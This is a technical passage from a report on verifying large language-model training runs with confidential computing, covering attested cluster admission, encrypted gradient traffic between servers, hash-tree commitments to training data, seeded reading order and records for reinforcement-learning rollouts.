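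The developer must also decide who sees the source. If it publishes everything, anyone can rebuild the image and look for flaws, even years later. Most developers regard their training code as a trade secret, so they may prefer to show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would read the source, build the image and sign a statement containing its hash. The verifier then depends on one auditor's skill and independence, though two states could each appoint their own auditor.

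As a compromise, the developer could publish the code that the certificate depends on most, such as the boot chain, the data loader and the record keeping, and show the rest only to the auditor. The auditor would still have to read all of the rest, because the developer could hide extra training text in what looks like a routine part of the model.

### What the host can still do

If the hardware withstands attack, the host cannot read or change the CVM's protected memory, load different firmware without changing the measurement, or reset a register. The host still controls the power, disks, network and scheduling of the virtual machines, and a badly designed training program could let it use that control to influence the model.

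| The host's action | What could go wrong | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stop a CVM | The run loses work and possibly records | Treat the gap as missing evidence; resume from a recorded checkpoint |
| Delay a file or a message | A time-out makes the program carry on without it | Wait or stop; never skip |
| Repeat, reorder or omit some driver commands | The GPU may do the wrong work | Stop on any error; ask NVIDIA how the driver detects this |
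| Serve a changed or outdated file | The program uses it, unless the file is on the hash-tree disk | Check every other file against a recorded hash |
| Start only some of the servers | The job adapts and trains on different batches | Refuse to train with fewer than the agreed 128 |
| Give the wrong time | An expired approval appears valid | Use a clock that the host cannot change |

For the clock, Meta uses a counter that AMD's processor protects from the host, and sets it at start-up from an authenticated time service.

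Delay needs the most attention because it looks harmless. Data loaders commonly skip files that arrive late so that one slow disk does not hold up the whole job. In an attested run, this lets whoever controls the host keep chosen data from the model by delaying it. The program would still be genuine, and each skipped file would look like an ordinary storage fault. A developer that also owns the data centre would have this control.

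### Identical code and correct code

A matching hash identifies a program but doesn't show that it does what the developer claims. For example, a program called "train on the published dataset" could contain a branch that adds other text at step 40,000, and its hash would not change when that branch ran.

Honest mistakes have the same effect. A bug might make the loader read one part of the dataset twice and skip another. All 128 servers would have the same bug, so comparing them would not reveal it.

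Trail of Bits assessed Meta's system by a standard it calls "eventual transparency", under which malicious code may be present as long as outsiders are likely to discover it eventually. This is a reasonable deterrent for a service that handles messages every day. But a model is released once, and discovering malicious code a year later does not recall the copies. The review should therefore finish before training starts, and the certificate should name the person or organisation that reviewed the image and list the parts they read.

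Testing can supplement reading the code. The auditor can run the approved image on a small dataset with a known result and compare its output with that of a separately written program. Trail of Bits recommends negative testing, which checks how a system behaves when a component fails or receives bad input, and believes this would have caught many of the problems in Meta's system. For the hypothetical run, the auditor could supply an altered data file, an unlisted setting or only 127 servers, and check that the program stops each time. These tests would miss a hidden branch that doesn't run until step 40,000, so somebody still has to read the code.

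## Joining many servers into one attested job

Suppose all 128 servers in the hypothetical run have passed their checks. The verifier holds 128 genuine CPU quotes and 1,024 genuine GPU reports, but these do not show that the servers trained one model together. Server 57 could have started the approved image and then sat idle while an ordinary machine took over its network address and sent the other servers gradients computed from undeclared text. The developer could also have used some of the servers for a different run with the same image.

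To rule this out, the servers need an agreed list of members and a way to recognise each other's messages. The developer can supply both using a signed file that describes the job, a small program that admits servers to it, and authenticated connections between the servers. The connections are the hardest part, because NVIDIA's protected modes block the fast route that gradients normally take between servers.

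### The cluster manifest

Before the run, the developer and the verifier agree on and sign a file that fixes what the job is and who may take part. For the hypothetical run, this cluster manifest would contain the following entries.

| Entry | Content | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | A random number for this run only | Passing off servers attested for another run |
| Verifier's public key | The key that must approve the coordinator | A second, secret coordinator |
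| Software image | The expected MRTD and RTMR values | Servers running other software |
| Configuration | The hash of the configuration file, which includes the master seed | Different settings on different servers |
| Data commitment | One hash that fixes the training data | Different or undeclared data |
| GPU requirements | B200, eight-GPU mode with encrypted NVLink, minimum firmware versions | Weaker protection on some servers |
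| Roster | Eight GPU identifiers for each of the 128 positions, and the same for a few spare servers | Extra, missing or duplicated servers |
| Rules | Exactly 128 servers at every step; a new attestation every hour; limits on replacements | Quiet changes during the run |

The host passes the manifest to each CVM at launch, because the manifest contains the image's measurements and so cannot be part of the image. The host also puts the manifest's 48-byte hash, M, in the quote's MROWNERCONFIG field. The software in the CVM hashes the manifest again and will not start if the result differs from M. The manifest includes the configuration file's hash, so M also covers the configuration, which no longer needs the field to itself.

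Naming the machines in the manifest helps if somebody extracts the signing key from one CPU, an attack TEE.fail demonstrated. Any genuine server running the approved image would do the same work, but if the manifest required only 128 such servers, that one key could produce quotes for many imaginary ones. When the manifest names each machine, the attacker also needs genuine reports from the GPUs listed for each position, and an inspector knows which machines to look for.

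### A coordinator that cannot favour the developer

The coordinator is the program that checks each server's evidence and decides whether to admit the server. It needs no GPU, and gradients never pass through it, so a small CVM is enough. The developer must not run it on an ordinary machine, where anyone with administrator access could make it issue a certificate to any computer. The verifier should attest the coordinator before the coordinator admits any servers.

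The host could still roll back the coordinator's record of past decisions. If the coordinator saves its list of admitted servers to disk, the host could stop the coordinator, restore an older copy of the disk and restart the coordinator, which might then fill position 57 a second time. To prevent this, the coordinator should write every decision to an append-only log that the developer does not control, and issue a certificate only after the log confirms the entry.

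A dishonest developer could also start two coordinators with the same manifest, train two models on different sets of servers and show the verifier only the better one. To prevent this, the verifier should sign only one coordinator key for each run identifier, and servers should accept only a coordinator whose key has that signature.

The verifier could instead run the coordinator on its own computer. This would remove the worry about the developer's host, but an outage at the verifier's end could stall an expensive run. Two rival states could each run a coordinator and have the servers require a certificate from both. Alternatively, every server could check every other one without a coordinator. This would take 128 × 127 = 16,256 checks instead of 128, which is feasible, but somebody would still have to tell the servers about replacements.

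Some of the necessary software exists. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential containers list a protocol for a key broker, a service that releases secrets to software that has passed attestation. The developer could build a coordinator on such a broker, but the notes do not mention a roster or a limit on the number of servers. A broker without either could give the same secret to a 129th server.

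### Admission, step by step

1. The verifier sends the coordinator a nonce and receives a CPU quote containing a hash of the nonce, M and the coordinator's public key. If the quote passes, the verifier signs that public key.
2. Each server starts the approved image, loads the manifest and generates a key pair inside its CVM.
3. The coordinator sends the server a fresh nonce. The server returns its CPU quote and eight GPU reports, tied together by hashes as described earlier, with its position in the roster added to the hash in the quote.
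4. The coordinator carries out all the checks for a single server. It also compares M and the GPU identifiers with the manifest, and rejects any GPU that it has already admitted in another server.
5. The coordinator signs a certificate which states that this server's public key holds, for example, position 57 in run M until a given time.
6. When all 128 positions are full, the coordinator signs the complete list of positions and public keys and sends it to every server. Each server checks the signature and counts the entries.
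7. The servers connect to one another. Each end presents its certificate and signs a fresh random value from the other end, and the two then agree on new encryption keys for that connection.
8. Before the first training step, the servers compare hashes of the list, the configuration and the starting weights. If any of them differ, the job stops.

The ordinary machine at server 57's address would now fail at the seventh step. It could copy the certificate, which is public, but could not sign with the private key inside server 57's CVM.

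The coordinator should keep all 1,152 quotes and reports so that the verifier can repeat the checks itself instead of relying on a decision by one program on one CPU.

Using a separate key for each connection and direction lets a receiver tell which server sent a message. It also prevents two servers from using the same AES-GCM counter value with the same key, which would let an eavesdropper learn enough to forge tags. A single key shared by all 128 servers would be simpler, but a receiver could not identify the sender and counter values could repeat. Even if every server connected to every other, the cluster would have only 8,128 connections.

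The message counter on each connection exposes repeated or reordered messages. The tag should also cover the step number and the block's position within the all-reduce, so that a software fault cannot add a valid block at the wrong step or position.

### Which deployment mode fits the protocol

NVIDIA documents three ways to use its protected GPUs, and they leave different people inside the trusted boundary.

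A confidential virtual machine whose image the customer controls best suits a run of several months. It keeps the host's software out, and its image can refuse logins from the developer. In the container mode, NVIDIA makes isolation conditional on separating the control plane (the software that schedules containers across a cluster) and enforcing a policy for each workload. A developer using this mode could let the scheduler start containers, but the coordinator should decide which ones join the job. Otherwise, whoever runs the scheduler could make that choice.

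The third mode is Confidential Bare Metal, which NVIDIA launched on 21 October 2026, according to 界面新闻. In this mode, the customer's own host software and administrators remain trusted, according to NVIDIA's documentation. The coordinator should therefore refuse such a server, because those administrators work for the developer whose training claim is being checked. The developer may still want to use this mode if it allows faster networking, and should ask NVIDIA whether it does.

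### Replacing a failed server

Over several months, some of the 1,024 GPUs will fail. Training software often carries on with fewer machines when this happens, but the manifest requires exactly 128 servers, so the other 127 have to stop. Suppose that server 57 fails:

1. The coordinator records the failure in the log and marks the current list of members as closed.
2. A spare server from the roster starts the approved image and goes through the same admission checks.
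3. The coordinator gives the spare a certificate for position 57 and signs a new list with a higher version number.
4. All 128 servers drop their old connections and agree on new keys. They refuse any server that presents the old list.
5. The servers load the last checkpoint with a recorded hash and continue from there.

The host can pause a CVM, and a paused server looks just like a failed one. If the host resumed the old server 57 after the spare had taken over, two genuine servers with valid keys would claim the same position. The others would reject the old one because the version number would show that its list was out of date.

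If a technician replaces a faulty GPU, the server's identifiers no longer match the roster. The coordinator should then treat the server as new, and the verifier has to approve the new identifiers. To avoid waiting overnight for approval, the developer should list enough spare servers at the start. Four spares would add 32 GPU identifiers to the roster's 1,024.

The developer also needs a limit on server replacements, because each one sends the job back to a checkpoint. A developer who disliked the last hour of training could blame a server, restart and hope for a better result. The log must therefore keep the records of the abandoned steps and the reason for the restart.

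### Why gradients cannot take their usual route

In most large clusters, gradients travel between servers by GPUDirect RDMA. The protected modes disable it because the GPU blocks outside devices, including the network card, from accessing its memory.

In its notes for driver 580, NVIDIA lists missing features that it might enable in a future release, but GPUDirect RDMA is not among them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which tested driver 595 in June 2026, reports that GPUDirect RDMA is blocked outright in confidential mode. The notes for NVIDIA's confidential containers, through version 1.1.0, add the B300 and newer software but do not mention RDMA. The developer should assume that the restriction still applies and ask NVIDIA about the exact driver it plans to use.

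Suppose the hypothetical run keeps one copy of the model on each server, spread over its eight GPUs. Each GPU holds the gradient for one eighth of the weights, or 10.25 GB at 2 bytes per value, and has to combine it with the matching eighths on the other 127 servers. A ring all-reduce among these 128 GPUs cuts the 10.25 GB into 128 blocks of about 80 MB and takes 254 rounds.

Without protection, the sending server's network card reads an 80 MB block directly from GPU memory and sends it over the network. The receiving server's card writes it into GPU memory, and the data doesn't pass through either CPU.

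In confidential mode, the same block takes a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the block and writes it to the NVIDIA driver's bounce buffer in unprotected memory.
2. The driver in the sending CVM checks the tag and decrypts the block into the CVM's private memory.
3. Software in the CVM encrypts the block again with the key for this connection and places it in another unprotected buffer, which the network card can read.
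4. The network carries the encrypted block to an unprotected buffer in the receiving server.
5. Software in the receiving CVM checks the tag and the counter, and decrypts the block into private memory.
6. The driver there encrypts it once more, with the session key of the receiving GPU, and writes it to a bounce buffer.
7. The receiving GPU checks the tag, decrypts the block and adds it to its own gradient.

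The block is encrypted three times and decrypted three times, and the CPUs perform four of these six operations. The Blackwell study traced the buffers and found that the Linux kernel's bounce buffers handled only disk and network traffic, while the NVIDIA driver managed separate bounce buffers for the GPU. Each GPU sends about 20 GB this way in every training step, over an encrypted link to the CPU that carried roughly 10 GB/s in the study's transfer test.

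The detour helps a verifier because the block is in the CVM's private memory between the second and third steps, where the training program can hash it and add the hash to its signed records. With GPUDirect RDMA, the gradient bypasses the CPU, so any such record would depend on the GPU or the network card.

### Encrypting in software

The developer can protect the path today by encrypting traffic between the CVMs in software. Linux includes WireGuard and IPsec, two standard protocols for encrypted tunnels. The kernel inside each CVM encrypts every packet before it reaches the unprotected buffer, and the kernel at the other end rejects packets with the wrong tag or a repeated counter. Both protocols can replace their keys during the run. WireGuard identifies each machine by a public key, so the coordinator's signed list can serve as the list of permitted peers.

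A tunnel also lets NCCL, NVIDIA's library for all-reduces, run unchanged over ordinary network connections, but this may be too slow. A faster design would use an add-on to NCCL that encrypts blocks on many CPU cores at once and lets the network cards move the encrypted data by RDMA between the unprotected buffers. The receiving CVM would still check every tag, so the cards and the host could only delay or drop data. But the auditor would have to read the add-on's new security code.

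Some InfiniBand switches can add up gradients as they pass, a common optimisation that reduces traffic. Software encryption prevents this because the switch cannot read the values. Giving the switch the keys would mean trusting the network's owner again, so the developer should turn this feature off.

### Encrypting in the network card

Network cards that encrypt traffic at high speed have been on sale for years, and using them would take work off the CPU. But encrypting on the card alone is not enough for a training claim, because the card sits outside the CVM. The CVM would have to pass the gradient to the card unencrypted, through memory that the host can read and write. The host could change the gradient, and the card would then attach a valid tag to the altered version.

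MACsec encrypts traffic one cable at a time, so each switch along the way decrypts the data and encrypts it again, and the switch's owner could change a gradient between those steps. IPsec can encrypt traffic all the way from one network card to the other, so the switches can't usefully alter it. Both types keep their keys in the network card, so the verifier would need evidence about the card's firmware.

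### Attaching devices directly with TDISP

TDISP, the standard for connecting a PCIe device directly to a CVM, addresses the gap between the CVM and the card. Intel's version is TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. They work in broadly the same way:

1. The CPU's security software opens an SPDM session with the device and checks its identity, much as the NVIDIA driver does with a GPU now.
2. The CPU and the device agree on keys for the PCIe link. From then on, their hardware encrypts and authenticates the traffic.
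3. The device locks its settings. If the host changes them later, the connection goes into an error state.
4. The CVM reads the device's certificates and measurements, and decides whether to accept it.
5. If it does, the CPU allows the device to read and write the CVM's private memory.

According to the Blackwell study, GPUDirect RDMA should become available inside the protected boundary if the GPU and the network card both support TDISP. An 80 MB block could then go from the GPU to the card without a bounce buffer. But TDISP protects the block only as far as the card, which still has to encrypt it for the network with keys it shares with the card at the other end. The full remedy therefore combines TDISP with encryption in the card. The block would still be encrypted several times, but by dedicated circuits.

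The verifier would have more to check. If each GPU has its own network card, as in many training servers, the hypothetical cluster has 1,024 cards, and each card needs a signed report, published reference values and a check for revoked certificates. The verifier would also have to trust the card's manufacturer, in addition to Intel and NVIDIA.

The table compares the options.

| Option | Protected against the host and network owner | Still exposed | Status |
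|---|---|---|---|
| Software encryption between CVMs | The whole path from one CVM to the other | Delays and dropped messages | Available in Linux; the Blackwell study did not test traffic between servers |
| Encryption in the card alone | The network, if encryption runs from card to card | The gradient between the CVM and the card | Cards on sale |
| TDX Connect, with encryption in the card | The whole path, including GPU to card | Delays and dropped messages; flaws in the card | TDISP was not shipping on the study's Intel and B200 system in June 2026 |
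| SEV-TIO, with encryption in the card | The same | The same | NVIDIA's container notes list only AMD's Milan and Genoa processors, which predate SEV-TIO |

Each of these standards needs support from the processor, and also from the GPU, network card, firmware, driver and operating system in the same release. The study's Intel processors belonged to the newest generation on NVIDIA's container list, but the direct path was still missing. For the hypothetical run, the developer should use software encryption and treat TDISP as a later improvement.

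Rack-wide protection on Vera Rubin would cut the roster to 15 members, but gradients would still have to cross a network between racks. According to MarketBeat, NVIDIA also sells a prewired group of seven racks, but two of these groups hold 1,008 GPUs, 16 fewer than the run needs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes no way to extend the protected domain from one rack to the next.

### What InfiniBand's keys do

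InfiniBand, a type of network common in training clusters, uses keys to isolate customers from one another. A cloud provider may cite this isolation, but the keys are more like ID numbers than cryptographic keys.

A partition key is a 16-bit number in the header of each packet. Fifteen of the bits identify a group of machines, and the remaining bit shows whether the sender is a full or a limited member. A port drops packets from groups it does not belong to. The subnet manager, the software that configures the network, assigns ports to groups.

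Remote direct memory access (RDMA) uses memory keys to control access. When a program allows other machines to use part of its memory, its network card creates a 32-bit key for that area. The program gives the key to a trusted partner, which includes it in each request, and the card refuses requests with the wrong key.

These keys stop one customer from reaching another customer's machines if the network's owner is honest. The owner runs the subnet manager and could add a 129th machine to the partition. The memory key travels unencrypted, so anyone who can watch the traffic can copy it and write to the same memory. InfiniBand packets carry checksums to detect accidental errors, but calculating them requires no secret, so someone who changes a gradient can calculate a new checksum to match.

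InfiniBand also has a management key, which stops other machines from reconfiguring a port. This too protects the owner's control of the network, but the verifier may distrust the owner.

The developer should still use partitions to keep outside traffic away from the job, but the certificate should not rely on them as evidence that a gradient came from a listed server.

### Public tests so far

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* reports the closest published test to the hypothetical run. The study trained a dense model of the same size, 41 billion weights, on eight B200s in one server with encrypted NVLink. It did not measure traffic between servers or the time needed for attestation, and it did not try to break the protection.

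Other work covers different parts of the problem. Atlas leaves coordination across training nodes to future work. ExclaveFL covers many participants, but they train separately and combine their updates once per round, which puts far less load on the network. Corvex's B200 announcement does not describe a training run.

None of these is a public demonstration of one training job running across several attested GPU servers, so there is no cluster size to report. A cloud company or AI developer may have run such a job without publishing it. A convincing public account would need to include the number of servers and GPUs, the protection mode, how traffic between servers was encrypted, and the attestation evidence from each server.

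The developer of the hypothetical run should therefore start with two servers and 16 GPUs, and try to break the protocol before expanding it. Useful tests include:

- an unlisted server that asks to join
- a listed server with a different manifest
- a changed gradient block and a repeated one
- an old server that returns after its replacement has started
- a coordinator that restarts from an old copy of its disk

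The job should stop or refuse the intruder each time, and the log should record the reason. The tests are worth repeating with eight servers and again with all 128, because a time-out that works for two machines may cause constant false alarms in a large cluster. Engineers will want to relax the rules if that happens, so it is better to find out before the verifier signs the manifest.

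## Binding the training data to the run

The cluster manifest contains one hash that commits to the training data, but the data are on storage that the host controls, and the start-up measurements do not cover them. The attested program therefore has to check all the data against the manifest as it reads them.

### Turning the corpus into one hash

Before the hypothetical run, the developer prepares its 24 TB of tokens as follows.

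1. It splits them into 48,000 files, called shards. Each holds 125 million tokens and takes up 500 MB.
2. It computes a hash for every shard, L_j = H(0 ‖ j ‖ r_j ‖ D_j), where j is the shard's number, D_j is its contents and r_j is a random value kept beside it.
3. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs, P = H(1 ‖ left ‖ right), and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. With 48,000 shards this takes 16 rounds.
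4. It puts the root in the manifest.

The shard's number stops the host from answering a request for shard 12 with shard 13. The 0 and the 1 stop anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as a shard. If the data are secret, the random value stops anyone with a copy of a suspected shard from hashing it to find out whether the developer used it. Guo and colleagues likewise combine the root of their dataset's tree with a random value.

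Each server can keep the full list of 48,000 hashes, which takes up only 1.5 MB, and recompute the root from it once. The tree mainly helps outsiders, because the developer can show them that one shard belongs to the corpus by revealing only that shard, its random value and 16 other hashes.

### Checking each shard on arrival

When a server needs a shard, it copies the whole file into the CVM's private memory, hashes that copy and compares the hash with the one on the list. If they match, it trains from the same copy. If they differ, it fetches the file again, and if they still differ, it stops rather than skip the shard.

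The processing needed depends on how fast a processor core can hash. Guo and colleagues took 687 ms to hash 1 GB inside a CVM with SHA-256, a standard hash function. SHA-256 works through its input in sequence, so this is in effect the speed of one core. Hashing was much slower in one test by Duddu and colleagues, which took 1.10 seconds for 100 MB of photographs, or about 91 MB per second. The table applies both rates to the hypothetical run, assuming it lasts 90 days.

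| | Whole run | Each of the 128 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data to check | 24 TB | 187.5 GB |
| Hashing at 687 ms per GB | 4.6 core-hours | 2.1 minutes on one core |
| Hashing at 91 MB per second | 73 core-hours | 34 minutes on one core |
| Average reading speed | 3.1 MB per second | 24 KB per second |

Either way, the load is negligible because the text is small relative to the computation used to train on it. Even a video collection a thousand times larger would occupy one core on each server for only about 36 hours at the faster rate.

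Checking adds more overhead when a program reads small pieces of data at random. Guo and colleagues package their dataset as a disk image and let the Linux kernel check each block against a hash tree, as described earlier for the main disk. Sequential reads were 62% slower than on an ordinary machine with an unprotected disk, although part of the slowdown came from the CVM itself. The lowest level of such a tree would also take up 187.5 GB for 24 TB of data.

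Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL*M*, use a different method for random reads. Their program hashes each record as it reads it and multiplies the hashes together in modular arithmetic:

MSH(M) = ∏ h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the collection of records read, h(b) is the hash of record b, and M_b is the number of times the program read it. The order of the reads doesn't affect the product, so the program needs to keep only one running value. Each b includes the record's position in the dataset, so the check detects a host that swaps records. On a CVM with one H100, training GPT-2 with 124 million weights took 425 minutes with this check and 401 without it. Hashing the dataset once in memory took about two seconds.

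The check took roughly 2.4 ms per record. If the hypothetical corpus were split into 1,024-token records, it would have 5.9 billion of them, and computing the products would take about 4,000 core-hours, or 31 per server. The developer could manage that, but checking whole shards takes much less compute and catches a false shard before the model trains on it, whereas the product reveals a change only after a complete pass over the data.

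### Deriving the reading order from a seed

A developer who can choose the order of the data can steer the model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* describes attackers who use the current weights to make up or rearrange a batch whose gradient pushes the weights in a chosen direction. To prevent this, both parties should agree on the order before training starts.

The developer first sends the verifier the root of the data. The verifier replies with a random number v, and both compute the master seed s = H(root ‖ v), which goes into the configuration file. This prevents the developer from arranging the shards to suit a seed it already knows, or from trying thousands of seeds and keeping the one it likes best.

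Every server then ranks the 48,000 shards by the value of H(s ‖ j). The server in position p, counting from 0 to 127, reads the shards ranked p, p + 128, p + 256 and so on, which gives it 375 shards. It distributes their contents among its eight GPUs. The developer should mix the documents thoroughly when it makes the shards, because otherwise each GPU would process long stretches from one source.

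Each server adds the number and hash of every shard to its signed records, and the verifier recomputes the order and compares it with the records. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already proposes a signed hash tree that covers the training data, the indices of each batch and the training method, but a complete check requires all the data again. In the attested run, the loader enforces the order, and the image's measurement covers the loader's code.

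### What the root leaves open

If all these checks pass, the verifier knows that the servers read exactly the bytes the root commits to, in the agreed order. The root doesn't show where the bytes came from, whether the developer had a right to use them or what they contain. It would be equally valid if the corpus were made up of pirated books, or if the shards labelled as web pages were full of medical text.

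Hashes cannot show that a particular work is absent from the training data, because they match only exact copies. A search for a book has to compare the text.

Evidence of the data's origin has to come from someone who knows it, such as a publisher who signs the hash of the collection it has licensed. Spoczynski and colleagues warn that even then, a dataset's producers may leave out or misstate what went into it.

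The developer should still record a declared source and licence for every shard and include this list in the commitment. The declarations may be false, but the developer cannot change them without detection after a complaint. Akgül and colleagues also commit to sources, licences and preprocessing, and add counters that limit how much each source contributes to a pass over the data. In the hypothetical run, such counters would detect the change in the proportion of medical text described earlier.

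### Laminator's attested tests of a dataset

To establish something about the contents, somebody has to run a test on them. *Laminator* lets the developer run the test without showing the data to the verifier, in four steps:

1. A small Python program runs in the TEE in place of the training program.
2. It hashes the dataset while loading it, as the training program does. For a large folder, it checks each file against a list of hashes, so that one short measurement can represent the whole folder.
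3. It computes the requested statistic, P, and writes it into a result along with the dataset's hash.
4. It puts a hash of the result in the free field of the processor's signed report.

The verifier keeps a list of approved programs and the kind of statement it accepts from each. For example, it rejects a statement about a model's accuracy from a program approved only for counting people by sex.

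Duddu and colleagues tested this on 2 MB of census records and 100 MB of face photographs. They attested the distribution of race and sex in each dataset, both overall and within each category the model was supposed to predict. Hashing and signing took 0.36% of the running time for the census records (36 ms in about 10 seconds) and 2.05% for the photographs (1.14 seconds in about 55). Signing took around 30 ms in both cases, so the extra time came from hashing the larger dataset.

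The method works for any property a program can compute from the data, such as the share of each group, the number of records or the relation between two labels. It cannot show that the labels are correct. Duddu and colleagues did not test their collection of film reviews because the text has no labels for race or sex.

This is a serious limitation for language models because most of their training text is also unlabeled. To report the share of medical text, a program usually needs another model to classify the documents, and that model will get some of them wrong. The attestation would show that the agreed classifier ran on the committed data and produced the stated total. Simpler tests, such as counting the tokens from each declared source or searching for questions from a public exam, avoid these errors.

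Chantasantitam and colleagues extended the approach to larger text collections with a program that calculated the distribution of an attribute across BookCorpus, a collection of books. With the data in memory, attestation added about four seconds to a 339-minute job. When the program read records from disk and multiplied their hashes, the job went from 332 minutes to 577. A developer would therefore do better to load and test one shard at a time.

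A verifier can combine such a result with *Laminator*'s proof of training, because both contain the hash of the same dataset.

### Filtering and tokenising before the run

The developer starts with raw documents, removes duplicates and unwanted material, and converts the rest into tokens. If it does this on ordinary machines, the root covers only the output, and a verifier could not tell whether the filter ran or whether somebody added text afterwards.

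To fix this, the preparation can run in an attested CVM. The program checks the raw shards against their own root, processes them, and signs a record containing the input and output roots and the hashes of its code, settings and tokeniser. The output root must match the one in the manifest. If deduplication, filtering and tokenisation are separate jobs, each needs such a record, and its output root must match the input root in the next job's record.

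Guo and colleagues built a step of this kind into their federated learning system. A small classifier removed toxic or abusive passages from each organisation's text. An auditor could confirm, without reading the text, that the training data had come out of the approved filter, and would also notice if someone had replaced the filter with a stricter one. Filtering took 257 seconds for each organisation, which added 2% to the time to train GPT-2.

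Filtering the hypothetical 6-trillion-token corpus would take much longer. If each organisation held a quarter of the 100-million-token collection used in that test, the same filter would need about 17,000 GPU-hours, or roughly 17 hours on 1,024 GPUs of that speed, which is a small part of a run lasting months. Hashing adds little time if the program works in memory. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured about one extra second on a four-minute preparation job, compared with 142 seconds when they hashed individual records from disk.

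A dataset's publisher may have released an ordinary hash of its files, which won't match the root of the developer's tree. Chantasantitam and colleagues handle this with a separate operation, in which an attested program reads the data once and signs the hash and the root together.

The chain of records always begins with data from outside, and the developer could have rewritten the "raw" documents beforehand. If the developer collects web pages itself, an attested program could download them and record each site's certificate, so the chain would start at the website. For older collections, the verifier has to rely on the publisher.

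### Data that the verifier may not read

The verifier may not be allowed to see some training data, such as a hospital's records or a licensed news archive. The owner can encrypt its shards and release the key only to servers that pass attestation, so the data can be read only inside CVMs that run software the owner has examined. The verifier sees the root and the results of attested tests instead of the data.

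The verifier may also want a person to look at some of the data. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement could inspect shards that the verifier picks at random after the developer has committed to the root. The auditor could use the hashes in the tree to confirm that the developer had handed over the right shards. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, notes that a random subset can establish properties of the whole data distribution.

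Suppose the auditor inspects 300 of the 48,000 shards at random. If 1% of all shards contain forbidden material, the chance of picking at least one such shard is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If only five shards contain it, the chance falls to about 3%. Sampling can therefore support a claim about the general make-up of the corpus, but not a claim that something is absent. To support a claim of absence, an attested program would have to search every shard.

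Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually reduce the need to trust the hardware for part of this binding. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a language model to a dataset that an authority has approved, without revealing the data or the weights. To save computation, it does not prove every training step, so a verifier who wants to check the steps would still need the records from an attested run. Akgül and colleagues offer a way to choose batches without disclosing which training records they contain, which could help where the reading order is sensitive.

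### Data that arrive or change during the run

A developer may want to change the data during the run, for example to add recent news, repair a damaged shard or remove documents after a complaint. Each change produces a new root. The verifier should sign the new root before any server uses it, and the log should record which shards changed and the training step at which the change takes effect. In Guo and colleagues' system, changing a dataset between rounds of training also produces a different hash in the records.

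Adding data during the run brings back the danger of made-up batches, because the developer then knows the weights and can write text to suit them. The rules could require the developer to commit to new data at least a day before using it, and the verifier could then supply a fresh random number to decide where the new shards go in the reading order. This would make it much harder to aim a batch at a particular step, but the developer could still write text that pushes any version of the model in the direction it wants.

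When training data arrives as a continuous stream, there may be no time to approve it first. The program can instead hash each block and write the hash to the outside log before training on it. The log then shows which bytes the model was trained on, but not that anyone fixed them in advance, and the certificate should not imply that anyone did.

### Text written by other models

Developers often include synthetic text, which another model has written. It can be sharded like any other text, and the root commits to it in the same way. Proving which model wrote it is harder, and this matters if that model's licence restricts training on its output or if the developer claims to have used no synthetic text.

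To show that a particular model wrote some of the training data, the developer can run that model in an attested CVM and sign records containing hashes of its weights, the prompts and the output. Each record should cover a large batch, so that the time spent hashing the model is spread over many outputs. In tests by Chantasantitam and colleagues on three language models, proving a single answer took 46–66% of the total time, because the program had to hash the whole model first. Over a session of 50 prompts, the share fell to 4–11%.

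If the developer buys synthetic text from a company that offers only online access to its model, the developer's CVM can record the text it received but cannot attest the company's model. No comparable method exists for proving that the training data contains no synthetic text, because a file of synthetic text looks like any other file and software that tries to recognise machine writing makes mistakes.

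### Reinforcement learning

The hypothetical run teaches the model only to predict text. Developers often continue with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts and the training program makes successful behaviour more likely. The attempts, called rollouts, are the training data. They depend on weights produced by the previous update, so the developer cannot commit to the rollouts in advance.

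Reinforcement learning also removes the protection that a fixed reading order gives. In ordinary training, a batch tailored to the current weights is a sign of manipulation, but in reinforcement learning every batch depends on the current weights. The verifier therefore has to check how each rollout was generated.

Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, faced a similar problem when they trained a model with 32 billion weights on rollouts from machines that outsiders had contributed. They trusted the machines that updated the weights but not the ones that generated the rollouts. Their system used several checks:

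- A formula based on the machine's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions determines which tasks a machine receives. A validator repeats the calculation, so the machine cannot pick easy tasks.
- Before generating anything, each machine compares a hash of the weights it has downloaded with the hash from the training machines.
- While generating, it commits to the model's internal values every 32 tokens. A trusted validator recomputes these values, up to 100 times faster than the original generation, and can detect a different or compressed model despite rounding differences between GPUs. The commitments lowered generation speed by about 1%.
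- Scores have to fall within fixed limits. A false score inside the limits would pass this particular check.

In an attested cluster, the servers that generate and grade the rollouts would sign their own records. Recomputing the model's internal values would still provide a useful second check that doesn't depend on the servers' signing keys.

A record has to identify the weights that generated each part of a rollout. In the system described in *RollVerify* (2026), the training program starts updating the weights as soon as enough rollouts are complete, and the unfinished ones then resume under the new weights. A single rollout can therefore contain text from several versions of the model, and a record that gave it only one version number would be partly false.

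The developer can record the following.

| Item | Record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Root of the task collection, and the seed that selects from it | Whether the tasks suit the declared purpose |
| Weights that wrote each part | Hash of the weights, with the first and last token | Little, if the generating server is attested |
| Rollout text | Hash of the full transcript, including any cuts | Nothing about the bytes; the contents need a test |
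| Grader written as code | Hash of the program and its settings | Whether it rewards the right behaviour |
| Grader that is itself a model | Hash of its weights, for every version | The same, and where its own training data came from |
| Human ratings | The rater's signature on the transcript and the score | Who held the key, and how carefully they judged |
| Replies from outside tools | Hash of the request and the reply | Whether the reply was genuine |

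Each server should write these records to the log before the training program uses the rollout. Otherwise the developer could generate many rollouts and log only the ones it wanted. Six hashes per rollout take 192 bytes, so ten million rollouts would need about 2 GB of log space. The developer would also have to keep the transcripts themselves, in case an auditor asked to see some.

Graders that are models need particular care if they keep learning during the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* lists reinforcement learning with learned graders among the settings where repeating a run is especially difficult. A hash of every grader version at least lets a verifier tell which version produced each score.

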